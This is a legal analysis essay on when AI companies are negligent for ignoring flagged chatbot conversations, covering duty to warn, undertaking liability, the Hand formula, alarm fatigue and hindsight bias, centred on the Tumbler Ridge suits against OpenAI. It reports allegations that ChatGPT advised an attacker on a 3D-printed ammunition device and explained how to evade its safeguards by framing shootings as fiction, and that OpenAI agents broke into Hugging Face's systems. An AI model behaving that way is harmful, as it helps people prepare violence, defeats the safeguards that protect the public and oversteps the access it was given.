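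Justice Anthony Kennedy's dissent in *Global-Tech* is useful to both sides. He wrote that "the law often permits probabilistic judgments to count as knowledge", so a company cannot defend itself just by saying that it was never certain. But he also pointed out that someone can see a high probability that something is true and still conclude that it is not. A reviewer who saw a score of 0.90, read the conversation and decided that it was fiction had actual knowledge of the words and the score, but not necessarily of a danger.

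In many monitoring systems, most flags are also wrong. One of Mukherjee and Chang's own examples is a man whom Chicago police arrested after an alert from ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire. He spent nearly a year in jail before prosecutors dropped the case for lack of evidence. The city's inspector general found that only 9.1 per cent of police responses to the alerts led to documented evidence of a gun-related offence, a finding the vendor disputes. Mukherjee and Chang treat this record as evidence that the vendor and the city had constructive knowledge that the alerts were unreliable. In a 2025 settlement of a related class action, the city agreed that an alert alone does not justify a stop or a pat-down.

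A history of unreliable alerts can show that an operator knew a single alert deserved limited trust. This helps an operator defend a decision not to call the police about one moderately high score, but it does not help one that never checked how accurate its alerts were or that ignored a series of alerts about the same person.

Defendants can also argue that knowing about misuse in general is different from knowing about a particular danger, and they are likely to cite the Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Supreme Court Rules in Two Major Social Media Cases*, relatives of Nawras Alassaf, who died in a 2017 ISIS attack on a Turkish nightclub, argued that Twitter knew ISIS was using its service and had done too little about it. They also sued Facebook and Google. The justices unanimously rejected the claim, Howe reports in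 *Supreme Court rules Twitter not liable for ISIS content*.

The case was quite different from a negligence claim because the family alleged that the companies had aided and abetted international terrorism. The question was whether the companies had culpably associated themselves with the attack, and carelessness would not have been enough. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2023) notes that the statute can still reach defendants who did not know about the specific attack. The claim failed largely because the companies had done little beyond creating their platforms. An AI operator can invoke the distinction between general and particular knowledge, but it fits badly when the operator's own staff have read a flag about a single account.

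*Cox v. Sony*, decided in March 2026, comes closer on its facts. Cox, an internet provider, received at least 163,148 copyright infringement notices in about two years and cut off 32 subscribers for infringement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. A jury awarded Sony and other music companies $1 billion, but the Supreme Court reversed. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that a provider is not liable merely because it knew of infringement and did too little to stop it, according to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Reverses $1 Billion Verdict, Rules Cox Not Contributorily Liable* (2026). The provider must have intended its service to be used for infringement. Seven justices joined that opinion, and the other two agreed only with the result, as Crouch (2026) notes in *Knowledge Isn’t Enough*.

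Cox had many specific warnings, so its records resemble a log full of flags. The Court held that knowledge and inaction were not enough for this type of copyright claim, which requires intent. It did not find that Cox lacked knowledge. Because negligence does not require intent, a claimant can accept everything in *Cox* and still argue that an AI company was careless.

### Overruled warnings and punitive damages

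The defence that nobody knew is weakest when someone recommended action and a more senior person refused. The refusal may show that the company understood a serious risk and chose to take it, which is closer to recklessness than to negligence. This difference has large financial consequences in some American states.

California's Civil Code allows punitive damages if the claimant proves "oppression, fraud, or malice" by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than "more likely than not". Malice includes despicable conduct carried out with "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's rights or safety. Staff who read a flag, believed it and went ahead for commercial reasons might meet this description, but a company that was slow or disorganised rarely will.

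California also generally requires that an officer, director or managing agent of the company committed, authorised or ratified the misconduct. In *White v. Ultramar* (1999), the state's Supreme Court defined managing agents as employees with substantial independent authority over decisions that ultimately determine company policy. The person who sets the referral threshold for the whole company might meet that definition, but a reviewer who closes individual cases probably does not, even with the title of manager.

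A reviewer's knowledge may therefore be enough to make the company pay compensation, but punitive damages require evidence about someone much higher up. In *Grimshaw*, for example, a former Ford engineer testified that top management had approved production knowing that the Pinto's tank was vulnerable and could be fixed cheaply. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, the trial judge cut this to $3.5 million, and the appeal court upheld the reduced sum.

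The allegation that executives overruled staff is therefore important in the Tumbler Ridge suits, if California law governs them. The claimants would need to show who refused the referral, what that person had read, and why they refused. An executive who read the conversation and honestly concluded that the threat was not credible may have been wrong, even careless, without consciously disregarding anyone's safety. If the executive had instead written that the threat looked real but a referral would attract bad publicity, that would be evidence of conscious disregard. In fatal cases, California families generally cannot recover punitive damages for the wrongful death itself and must seek them through a claim on behalf of the dead person's estate.

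### Which kinds of inaction show the most knowledge?

The four kinds of inaction can be ranked, though the order is only a starting point. A partial response by a person, such as banning a user, ranks above a dismissed flag because the person has accepted at least part of the warning.

| Rank | Kind of inaction | Knowledge it tends to show | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overruled recommendation | Actual knowledge of the warning, at two levels of the company | Whether the senior person believed the warning |
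| 2 | Partial response by a person | Actual knowledge of the material, and acceptance that something was wrong | Whether staff saw a danger to anyone or only a breach of the rules |
| 3 | Dismissed flag | Actual knowledge of whatever the reviewer read | How much they read, and whether they reasonably thought it harmless |
| 4 | Unseen flag | Constructive knowledge at most, unless someone deliberately avoided looking | Whether a careful company would have read it |

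An automatic response that no employee saw belongs in the bottom row with unseen flags. ChatGPT's advice to Adam Raine to seek help may have been such a response. The details of a record can also change the order. A reviewer's note that reads "credible threat, but below our threshold, closing" counts as a dismissed flag, but it is stronger evidence of knowledge than a ban with no explanation.

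## When does knowing about a danger create a duty to act?

In common-law countries, a person who knows that someone else is in danger generally has no legal duty to help. A strong swimmer can watch a stranger drown without being liable to the family. Gringras's *Defensive AI*, a draft article about chatbots that hold back medical information, cites an 1897 New Hampshire case for this rule, and American courts still apply the rule. Its defenders say that people who have done nothing wrong should be free not to get involved, and that when a whole crowd could have helped, there is no fair way to choose who should pay.

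The rule also benefits companies, because proof that reviewers read a user's messages and understood the danger does not prove that their employer had a duty to act. Without a duty, it makes no difference how carelessly the reviewers handled the flag. Judges usually decide whether a duty exists, and they can do so before the claimants have seen the log. OpenAI is seeking such a decision in its motion to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits.

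A high classifier score does not by itself create a duty to act, at least in California. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), athletes whose coach had sexually abused them sued the sport's governing bodies for failing to protect them. The state's Supreme Court held that such claimants must first show a special relationship or some other recognised source of duty. Courts can then use considerations such as the foreseeability of the harm to limit that duty, but not to create one. A score of 0.99 might make an attack more foreseeable, but the claimant would still have to show why the company had a duty to prevent it.

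### When the operator's own system is the danger

The rule protects bystanders, not operators whose own systems injure someone. California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Elaine Herzberg's family would not have needed to show an earlier relationship with Uber, because Uber had put the car on the road. The same reasoning covers OpenAI's agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company owes a duty of care with or without an alert, so an alert about agents like these helps to show whether the company met that duty.

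Even here the duty has limits, particularly when the only loss is money. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that businesses near a gas leak could not recover purely financial losses, even though the gas came from the defendant's own storage facility. A company that loses money because an AI agent disrupted its systems might be unable to recover for the same reason.

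A chatbot company that flags a dangerous user is harder to classify. It observes the user, as a bystander might, but it also supplies the software that answers the user's messages. Claimants have three main arguments that the company owed a duty, based on its relationship with the user, its decision to start monitoring, and the chatbot's contribution to the harm.

### Special relationships and *Tarasoff*

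The leading case on when a relationship creates a duty to act is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital, told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The clinicians concluded that he needed to be confined, and they notified the campus police. The police found him rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. According to her parents' complaint, the head of the psychiatry department then overruled the clinicians and ordered staff to take no further steps to confine him. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her.

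The California Supreme Court held that therapists have a special relationship with their patients. If a therapist determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. The court had first described this as a duty to warn. On rehearing, it broadened this to a duty to protect, which might mean warning the potential victim, calling the police or taking other reasonable steps.

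The court found that the campus police, by contrast, had no duty to warn Tarasoff because they had no special relationship with her or with Poddar, even though they had been told of the threat and had questioned him. The police knew roughly what the therapists knew, so the difference in outcome came from the relationship. This part of the decision gets much less attention than the part about therapists, but it helps OpenAI a good deal.

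Later law narrowed the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender had said that he would kill a child in his neighbourhood if released. The county released him and he carried out the threat, but the California Supreme Court found no duty to warn because he had not identified which child. A 1985 state statute shielded psychotherapists from liability unless the patient had communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. It also allowed therapists to satisfy the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. A 2013 amendment changed the wording from a duty to "warn and protect" to a duty to "protect", but therapists can still satisfy it in the same way.

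Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 states that impose a duty on therapists to warn or protect. Another 17 permit therapists to warn but do not require it, and four recognise no duty in any form.

Suppose a court did treat an AI company like a therapist. In the invented example of the user who writes about attacking a former workplace, a reviewer who learned the employer's name could probably identify the people at risk. If the user wrote only about "work" and never named a town, *Thompson* would be a serious obstacle to finding a duty. For Tumbler Ridge, it matters whether the attacker mentioned her school or anyone in it, which the chat logs that Judge Corley ordered released should help to show.

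Lior nevertheless thinks that courts should consider a narrow duty for AI companies. She starts from the reasoning behind *Tarasoff*, that someone with special knowledge of a danger, and some responsibility for the person who poses it, should protect the likely victims. She argues that warning is easier to justify for a general-purpose chatbot company than for a therapist, because the company's duty of confidentiality is much weaker than the therapist's strict one. The duty would cover only conversations that automated systems had already flagged, so companies would not need to open everyone else's. She regards the Tumbler Ridge case as relatively straightforward, since classifiers flagged the account and people reviewed it.

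A warning does less harm if a chatbot company owes its users little confidentiality, but the lack of confidentiality can also weaken the case for a duty to warn. Strict confidentiality is part of what makes therapy a special relationship. Without it, a judge may conclude that the company has an ordinary commercial relationship with its users, in which case *Tarasoff* doesn't apply.

Lior accepts that violence is also hard to predict. Even trained therapists struggle to say which patients will become violent, and a content reviewer may have no clinical training and no chance to question the user. Because so many people write violent things online, she expects that a duty to act would produce many false positives. She also worries that a broad duty would encourage surveillance and might lead some companies to stop looking for threats.

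### The therapist comparison in the Tumbler Ridge suits

Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, made the comparison with *Tarasoff* in a filing on 29 October 2026. He argued that ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including the attacker, so OpenAI had a similar responsibility to act on its reviewers' warnings. OpenAI and Altman replied in their motion of 18 November that "neither defendants nor ChatGPT are 'licensed psychotherapist[s]' under California law", McIntyre reports.

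That reply is accurate, but it may not settle the question. *Tarasoff* based the duty on the relationship between therapist and patient, and the later statute limits when a licensed therapist has to pay. OpenAI falls outside the statute, so it cannot use that protection, but whether some other relationship could create a duty is a separate question.

*Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) is a better authority for OpenAI. Pastors had counselled a suicidal young man who later killed himself, and his parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a mental-health professional. The California Supreme Court refused to impose that duty on counsellors who were not therapists. The pastors knew the man personally, so they had a closer relationship with him than OpenAI's reviewers had with any user. Stacey would probably have to distinguish the case by pointing to the danger to other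 people, or to the way OpenAI designed and sold its product.

Some people use chatbots in place of therapy. According to Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026), OpenAI's founder suggested that conversations with AI tools might deserve confidentiality like a therapist's. Ryan Calo, the lab's co-director, pointed out that a therapist who knows someone will get hurt has an obligation to warn them. He wondered whether the same should apply "to the extent that someone is substituting chat for a therapist". It would be awkward for a company to claim a therapist's confidentiality while rejecting the duty that limits it, but a public remark about privacy falls far short of proving a legal relationship.

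OpenAI also says that ChatGPT advised the attacker more than 500 times to seek professional help. This supports its position that the chatbot was directing her towards therapy rather than providing it. The claimants can use the same figure as evidence that she kept bringing serious problems to ChatGPT.

When the user is the person in danger, the company at least has a relationship with the potential victim. Lior discusses *Gavalas v. Google*, in which a father alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot encouraged his son to kill himself. According to the complaint, the son's account was flagged 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content, and Google never restricted or suspended it. Lior suggests that companies could restrict such accounts or ask users to name an emergency contact. *Tarasoff* gives these families limited help, because in *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978) a California appeal court declined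 to extend the *Tarasoff* duty to warn to cases where patients threaten only themselves. The court accepted that a psychiatrist may have to take other precautions for a suicidal patient, so a claim about how the company handled the account might be more likely to succeed than a claim that it should have called the parents.

### Does starting to monitor create a duty?

Someone who had no duty to help can acquire one by starting to help. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American common law, covers this in two sections.

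- Section 323 covers a person who undertakes services for someone else and should recognise that those services are necessary for that person's protection. The helper is liable for physical harm caused by carelessness if the carelessness increased the risk, or if the harm came about because the other person relied on the help.
- Section 324A covers harm to a third party. The third party can recover if the carelessness increased the risk, if the helper had taken over a duty that someone else owed to the third party, or if the harm resulted from reliance by either of them.

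Gringras applies section 323 to medical questions. He argues that an AI company has no obligation to answer them, but once it chooses to, it must use reasonable care. A chatbot that detects signs of a dangerous illness and replies that headaches are common may leave the user worse off than no answer would, because the user stops worrying and doesn't see a doctor.

He relies on two New York cases. In *Zelenko v. Gimbel Bros.* (1935), a woman fell ill in a department store. The staff moved her to the infirmary, where she died six hours later. The store did not owe her medical care, but by moving her out of sight it prevented anyone else from calling an ambulance. In *Florence v. Goldberg* (1978), the police had regularly posted a guard at a school crossing, and parents had come to depend on it. A car struck a child on a day when no guard came, and the city was liable.

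A claimant could similarly try to argue that because OpenAI chose to look for violent users and told the public that it refers some of them to the police, it must do this carefully. Section 324A would be the relevant section for Tumbler Ridge, because the victims were third parties. The claimant would have difficulty showing that OpenAI's conduct left the victims worse off than if it had never monitored anyone. Without monitoring, nobody at the company would have known about the account, and nobody in the town appears to have taken fewer precautions because they trusted OpenAI to report threats.

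The California Supreme Court took a strict view of this in *Paz v. State of California* (2000). A motorcyclist was injured at a dangerous junction where a developer had been slow to install traffic lights. The court reasoned that the delay had failed to reduce the danger but had not increased it. Failing to pass on a warning looks very similar to that delay.

The claimants could reply that OpenAI's ban made matters worse. The attacker moved to a second account that the company did not identify, so the ban hid her from the company roughly as the infirmary hid the sick woman from other shoppers. To succeed, they would need evidence that somebody would have stepped in if the first account had stayed open. That seems doubtful, because OpenAI's reviewers had already seen that account and decided against a referral.

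Gringras also says that a defendant is responsible only for the services it actually undertook, in reply to the objection that his theory would make every search engine liable. He cites *Bell v. Hutsell* (2011), in which Illinois parents had said they would not allow drinking at their son's party. Two teenagers died in a car crash after leaving the party, and the state's Supreme Court found that the parents had not taken on a duty to protect them. OpenAI could argue that it undertook to refer only credible and imminent threats. On that view, a reviewer who misapplied the threshold may have breached the duty, but the duty would not cover the company's choice of a strict threshold. The claimants would then depend heavily on the review notes.

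Jane Doe has a better undertaking claim than the Tumbler Ridge families. When she reported her stalker, an OpenAI employee emailed back that the company was reviewing her report. If she put off going to the police or court because she believed the company was dealing with it, section 323's reliance test fits her case well. A California appeal court allowed a comparable claim in *Morgan v. County of Yuba* (1964), where a sheriff promised to warn a woman before releasing a man who had threatened her, but failed to warn her. Doe would have to prove that she changed her plans because of the email, which promised only a review and so gave her less to rely on than the sheriff's promise did.

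### When the chatbot helped

The other way to establish a duty is to argue that the company contributed to the harm rather than merely failing to prevent it. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Will Your "Smart" Devices and AI Apps Have a Legal Duty*, the law professor Eugene Volokh separates this argument from *Tarasoff*. He is sceptical of *Tarasoff*, which he considers a large step beyond traditional rules because it requires people to prevent harm to which they contributed nothing. He acknowledges that most judges who have considered the question disagree with him. But he regards it as well established that people must take reasonable care when they do something that might help someone else cause harm. The usual example is lending a car to a dangerous driver.

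For a flagged account, this argument depends on what the chatbot wrote back. According to a Canadian Press summary of articles in the magazine *Mother Jones* that relied partly on unnamed sources, ChatGPT praised an ammunition device that the Tumbler Ridge attacker had 3D-printed and later advised her on improving it. It also reportedly explained how she could get round its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction. If the logs confirm this, the claimants can argue that OpenAI's product assisted her, without having to show that anyone at the company resembled a therapist.

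OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively, and says that ChatGPT refused the attacker's requests more than 1,800 times. Those refusals don't excuse one answer that gave real help, but they are relevant to whether OpenAI designed the product with care. They are also evidence that the software detected an unacceptable request each time, which could weaken OpenAI's claim that it saw no credible planning. Some of those requests, however, may have had nothing to do with violence against real people.

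OpenAI's argument about timing is stronger. The plaintiffs allege that an update in autumn 2025 made violent material easier for her to obtain. OpenAI replies that after a series of safety messages she complained about the new version and said she would switch to another AI tool, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 per cent. If so, it is harder to prove that the chatbot contributed much to an attack the following February. Ayanian explains in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that California's test for causation is whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm.

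Even proof that the chatbot contributed to an attack might not create a duty to call the police. It might show only that OpenAI should have built a safer chatbot, and the flag would then be evidence that the company knew about the defect. Section 321 of the Restatement might create that duty, because it requires a person who realises that their earlier act has created an unreasonable risk to take reasonable care to prevent the harm. A company that learned from a flag that its chatbot had helped someone prepare an attack would fit that description, and closing the account might not be enough.

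Claimants can also sue under strict product liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product without proof of carelessness, so a claim can succeed without any reference to a flag. Ayanian notes that courts have usually treated software as a service, to which strict liability does not apply. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to proceed with product claims over a chatbot she blamed for her son's suicide, but other courts don't have to follow that ruling.

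Volokh also asks how far the principle would extend. A car contributes to the harm its drunk driver causes, so a court might have to decide whether manufacturers must build cars that report erratic driving to the police. He suggests that judges or legislators may need to limit existing law so that it doesn't push companies into surveillance. This objection is much weaker when a company has already read the messages and found that its product gave dangerous help.

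### The free-speech and Section 230 defences

OpenAI argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot as it protects books and video games. A difficulty for this argument is that a chatbot writes to one person about that person's plans, while a book has the same text for every reader. In *Garcia*, the judge was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that early stage of the case.

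The issue has come up again in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI says it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A victim's widow responds that the company cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). OpenAI would have a harder time claiming ignorance about Tumbler Ridge, where it had flagged and reviewed the account.

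Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that "another information content provider" supplied. Gringras thinks the section almost certainly does not cover a chatbot's answers, because the company's own software writes them. Two of the statute's original sponsors said the same in 2023, and Character Technologies did not raise the defence in *Garcia*.

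Section 230 may not bar a claim about an ignored flag, even though the user wrote the messages that the company failed to act on. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), the federal appeals court that covers California let a woman sue a modelling website for failing to warn her about two men who used it to find rape victims. The court reasoned that a warning would not have required the website to remove or edit anything its users had posted. It left open whether the website had a duty to warn, so if the Tumbler Ridge claimants defeated the Section 230 defence, they would still face the harder problem of establishing a duty.

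### How British Columbia law might differ

If the cases move to British Columbia, neither of those American defences would apply as such. The test for duty is also more open. Canadian courts first ask whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable and whether the relationship between the parties was close enough to make a duty fair. They then ask whether any wider policy reason counts against recognizing one.

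But Canada has its own version of the no-duty rule. In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the hosts of a private party owed no duty to a young woman who was paralysed in a crash caused by a guest driving home drunk. The court described three situations in which courts had required a defendant to act: where it invites others into a risk that it created or controls, where it supervises a vulnerable person, and where it runs a public or commercial operation that carries responsibilities to the public. A company that sells a chatbot to millions of people could plausibly fall under the third, and perhaps the first if the chatbot encouraged the attacker. But the court's examples, such as a bar serving alcohol to someone who will drive, involved much more direct contact with the danger.

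CBC News' *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting victim suing OpenAI* describes a claim in the province's Supreme Court that tries to combine these ideas. The mother of an injured 12-year-old alleges that ChatGPT's design risked making users psychologically dependent on it, and that OpenAI "had specific knowledge of the shooter's long-range planning" but took no steps to act on it. Dependence would help show a close relationship between OpenAI and the attacker, but the mother still has to connect OpenAI with her daughter. The allegation that OpenAI took no steps is too strong if the ban counts as one.

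The difference in available damages may matter more to the families than the difference in the duty test. The plaintiffs in California argued on 5 November that British Columbia's wrongful death rules could limit some of them to recovering little more than funeral costs. Those rules do not restrict injured survivors' own claims. Keeping the cases in California would not guarantee that California law applies, because a court there can apply another jurisdiction's law to an issue if that jurisdiction has the stronger interest in it.

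## When is it negligent to leave a warning unanswered?

If a court finds that an operator owed a duty to the injured people, the injured people must still prove breach and causation. No company can investigate every flag thoroughly, so a court needs some way to decide how much effort was enough.

### Weighing the risk against the cost

American lawyers often describe reasonable care with a formula from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944, the barge *Anna C* broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor after workers from a tug had adjusted her mooring lines. She drifted into a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in her hull, and she sank. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but her attendant had left the previous afternoon, so nobody aboard noticed the leak. Hand had to decide whether the company responsible for the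 barge was partly to blame because the attendant was absent.

Hand reasoned that the duty to take precautions depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

For example, if a $500 repair would remove a 1 per cent chance of a $100,000 loss, the expected loss (P × L) is $1,000, so a careful owner would pay for the repair.

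Hand held that the company should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, because wartime crews were constantly moving barges around the harbour in a hurry. He left open whether it needed anyone there at night, and remarked that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". Confinement aboard would burden the attendant rather than the company, so the original opinion gives some support for counting burdens on others, such as users whom an AI company wrongly reports to the police.

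Feldman and Kim argue in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* that Hand's own test differs somewhat from the one economists now use, which compares the cost of one further precaution with the risk it would remove. That modern test suits disputes about flags because the company is already monitoring, and the argument is usually about one more step, such as opening a conversation or calling the police.

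### When the whole industry does too little

An operator may argue that its competitors do no more than it does. Judge Learned Hand considered that defence in the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia to New York each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, which would have let its master hear an evening forecast of strong winds in time to take shelter.

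Only one line of coastal carriers equipped its tugs with receivers, so the tugs' owner had followed normal practice. The court still held the tugs liable. Hand wrote that an industry "never may set its own tests" because all of its members may have been slow to adopt a useful device. A receiver was cheap and fairly reliable, and it warned the crew of dangers they couldn't learn about any other way.

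OpenAI could therefore use evidence that its rivals also referred only imminent threats to the police, but the evidence would not be a complete defence. The radio comparison is imperfect, since a master could act on a forecast by entering a harbour, while a company that acts on a flag may expose an innocent person to a police visit. But it fits rather well when a company runs a classifier and leaves its queue unread. The tugs did carry radios, which belonged to the masters personally, but the sets were broken and the owner did not supervise them.

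### Why a reviewed flag counts for more

Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot in a year, and 100 of them are planning an attack. A classifier flags 90 of those 100, but also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else, or about 100,000 people. Only about 0.09 per cent of its flags are correct, because there are so many more harmless users than people planning attacks.

Reviewers then read all the flagged conversations. They keep 72 of the real cases and about 1,000 of the false ones, so about 6.7 per cent of the flags they keep are real. A kept flag is about 75 times more likely to be real than a flag before review, but reviewers also dismiss the flags on 18 people who were planning an attack.

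To put these figures into the Hand formula, suppose that:

- half of the real planners would go on to attack, and a referral would stop 40 per cent of those attacks, so referring a real planner prevents an attack one time in five;
- each attack causes harm worth $10 million;
- each referral takes $1,000 of company and police time;
- a wrongly reported person suffers $10,000 worth of distress, lost privacy and risk from the police encounter.

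For a reviewed flag, P × L is 0.067 × 0.2 × $10 million, or about $134,000. The burden is $1,000 plus a 93.3 per cent chance of the $10,000 cost, or about $10,300.

| Possible step | Chance that the user is a real planner | Burden (B) | Expected harm prevented (P × L) | Careless to omit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report a raw flag to the police | 0.09% | About $11,000 | About $1,800 | No |
| Report a reviewed flag to the police | 6.7% | About $10,300 | About $134,000 | Yes |
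| Have a person review a raw flag | 0.09% | About $120 | About $1,400 | Yes |

The burden in the last row is an assumed $10 for the review plus the average cost of the referrals that follow. On these figures, a company has no reason to report a raw flag to the police but a very good reason to review it. A claimant whose case rests on an unseen flag should therefore argue that the company failed to review the flag, not that it failed to report it.

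The result for raw flags depends heavily on the assumptions. Suppose a referral stops 40 per cent of attacks, an attack would kill eight people and each death counts as $10 million. P × L for reporting a raw flag then rises to about $14,400, which is more than the burden, so it would seem careless not to report 100,000 people to the police. However, the police could not properly investigate so many tips, so a referral would stop a far smaller share of attacks. At 4 per cent, P × L would fall to about $1,400.

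Lior points out in *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* (2026) that therapists see dozens of patients, while AI platforms have hundreds of millions of users. Her proposed duty to warn would begin only after a person has reviewed the flag, which makes good sense given the numbers above.

### How jurors weigh the same numbers

Jurors may not follow the Hand formula even when they have all the figures. In *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* (2025), Jaeger gave 1,046 people short negligence cases that stated the burden of precaution, the probability of harm and the size of the loss in plain language. Across five experiments, the probability of harm influenced their judgments more than the formula allows.

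In one experiment, 209 participants rated the negligence of a company that ran a cricket club beside a public park and had not put up a safety net. Depending on the version, a net cost $4 or $14,400, and the chance of a ball hitting someone within three years was 1 or 40 per cent. On an eight-point scale, the average rating rose from about 6.5 at the lower probability to 7.2 at the higher one. The cost of the net had no significant effect, though it did when the defendant was an individual.

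Jaeger acknowledges that the lack of an effect from cost may be due to chance. If cost really has no effect on jurors, an operator will get little sympathy by explaining that reading every flag would have been expensive, and the argument about how likely the danger was becomes very important. If a claimant's lawyer tells jurors that a message scored 0.86, they may think an attack was 86 per cent likely. In the invented example, a raw flag had a 0.09 per cent chance of being real. To correct that impression, an operator would need evidence of how often its past flags proved real.

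### Alarm fatigue

The formula also assumes that reviewers read the last flag of the day as carefully as the first. Hospital research on alarm fatigue gives good reason to doubt this. People who hear too many alarms, especially ones that need no action, gradually become less responsive.

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units for 31 days. Monitors for 461 patients produced more than 2.5 million alarms, including about 187 audible ones per bed per day. Specialist nurses checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and found that 88.8 per cent were false.

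*Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide et al., 2015) tested whether nonactionable alarms slow nurses' responses. The researchers recorded 210 hours of video of 36 nurses caring for 40 patients in a children's hospital, and measured how long the nurses took to respond to potentially critical alarms when no clinician was in the room.

| Alarms needing no action in the previous two hours | Estimated response, general ward | Estimated response, intensive care |
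|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 7.7 minutes | 2.8 minutes |
| 30–79 | 11.5 minutes | 5.3 minutes |
| 80 or more | 15.6 minutes | 8.5 minutes |

The pattern is what alarm fatigue would produce, but the sample was too small to adjust for the nurses' workload or how ill the patients were. Nurses may also have had good reasons for their delays. In a later study led by Bonafide, only 50 of 11,745 alarms needed action, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms*. Nurses in that study seem to have been triaging alarms rather than treating them with indifference. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that they took 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for lethal heart rhythms and 10.4 minutes for the rest.

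Much of the other evidence is weaker. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications and found that alarm fatigue was most often measured with questionnaires. The size of the effect may also be quite different for content reviewers, who work through a queue on a screen rather than listening for alarms.

Alarm fatigue can help either side in a lawsuit. It makes a reviewer's mistake easier to understand, but the company chose the threshold, the caseload and the number of staff. Federal health officials found that alarm fatigue contributed to a patient's death in 2010. Nurses did not recall hearing repeated warnings of the patient's low heart rate. An AI company that gives each reviewer sixty flags an hour, nearly all of them false, can foresee similar lapses. It can also defend a higher threshold by arguing that fewer false alarms help reviewers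 notice real ones. That defence would be much more persuasive if the company had tested the change and recorded which real cases the higher threshold would miss.

### Judging a decision after the harm

A court should judge the company by what it knew, or should have known, when it decided whether to act on the warning. Jurors find this difficult because they already know about the harm. Psychologists call the resulting error hindsight bias, in which people who know the outcome overestimate how likely it looked beforehand.

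In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested how hindsight affects judgments of negligence. They played a half-hour recording with slides to 76 Stanford undergraduates, who considered whether a city should pay $100,000 a year for someone to watch a drawbridge through the winter. A flood would cause $1 million of damage, so under the Hand formula the city should pay if the yearly chance of a preventable flood exceeded 10 per cent.

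One group took the city's position before any flood and decided whether to hire the operator. The others acted as jurors after a flood had damaged a bakery. In the first group, 24 per cent chose to hire the operator, but 57 per cent of the jurors held the city liable for not hiring one. The judge had warned half of the jurors about hindsight and asked them to imagine other outcomes. This made almost no difference, as 56 per cent of them found the city liable, compared with 58 per cent of those who heard no warning.

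The participants were students who decided alone, and the mock jurors received no instruction on the burden of proof. These conditions may have exaggerated the difference. *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* reports an experiment in which professional judges also showed hindsight bias when assessing negligence in a criminal case. Psychiatrists have shown a more limited effect. When they knew that a patient had later become violent or suicidal, they rated the earlier risk as higher but were not more likely to judge the care substandard.

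A better jury instruction might reduce hindsight bias. The warning Kamin and Rachlinski tested failed, but *I Knew It All Along* (Conklin, 2022) reports promising results from a different instruction. An operator can also show jurors similar flags that weren't followed by an incident, so that they see the choice as the reviewer saw it.

The outcome still matters because it can be evidence of the earlier risk. *Hindsight Evidence*, a law review article, criticises courts for not considering systematically when it is. If an engineer gives a bridge a one-in-a-million chance of collapsing and it falls down within a year, we should doubt the estimate. An attack by one flagged user is much weaker evidence that the company's estimate was wrong. In the invented example, the company expects 90 real planners among its 100,090 flags, and about half of them to attack if nobody intervenes. One attack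 is therefore consistent with its low estimate for each flag, though many more attacks than expected would not be.

### Breaking the company's own rules

A log may show that staff broke their company's own rules for handling flags. American courts commonly let a jury consider such a breach as evidence of negligence, but the breach alone does not prove it. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), for example, the California Supreme Court allowed a jury to consider a police department's driving rules as evidence of what due care required.

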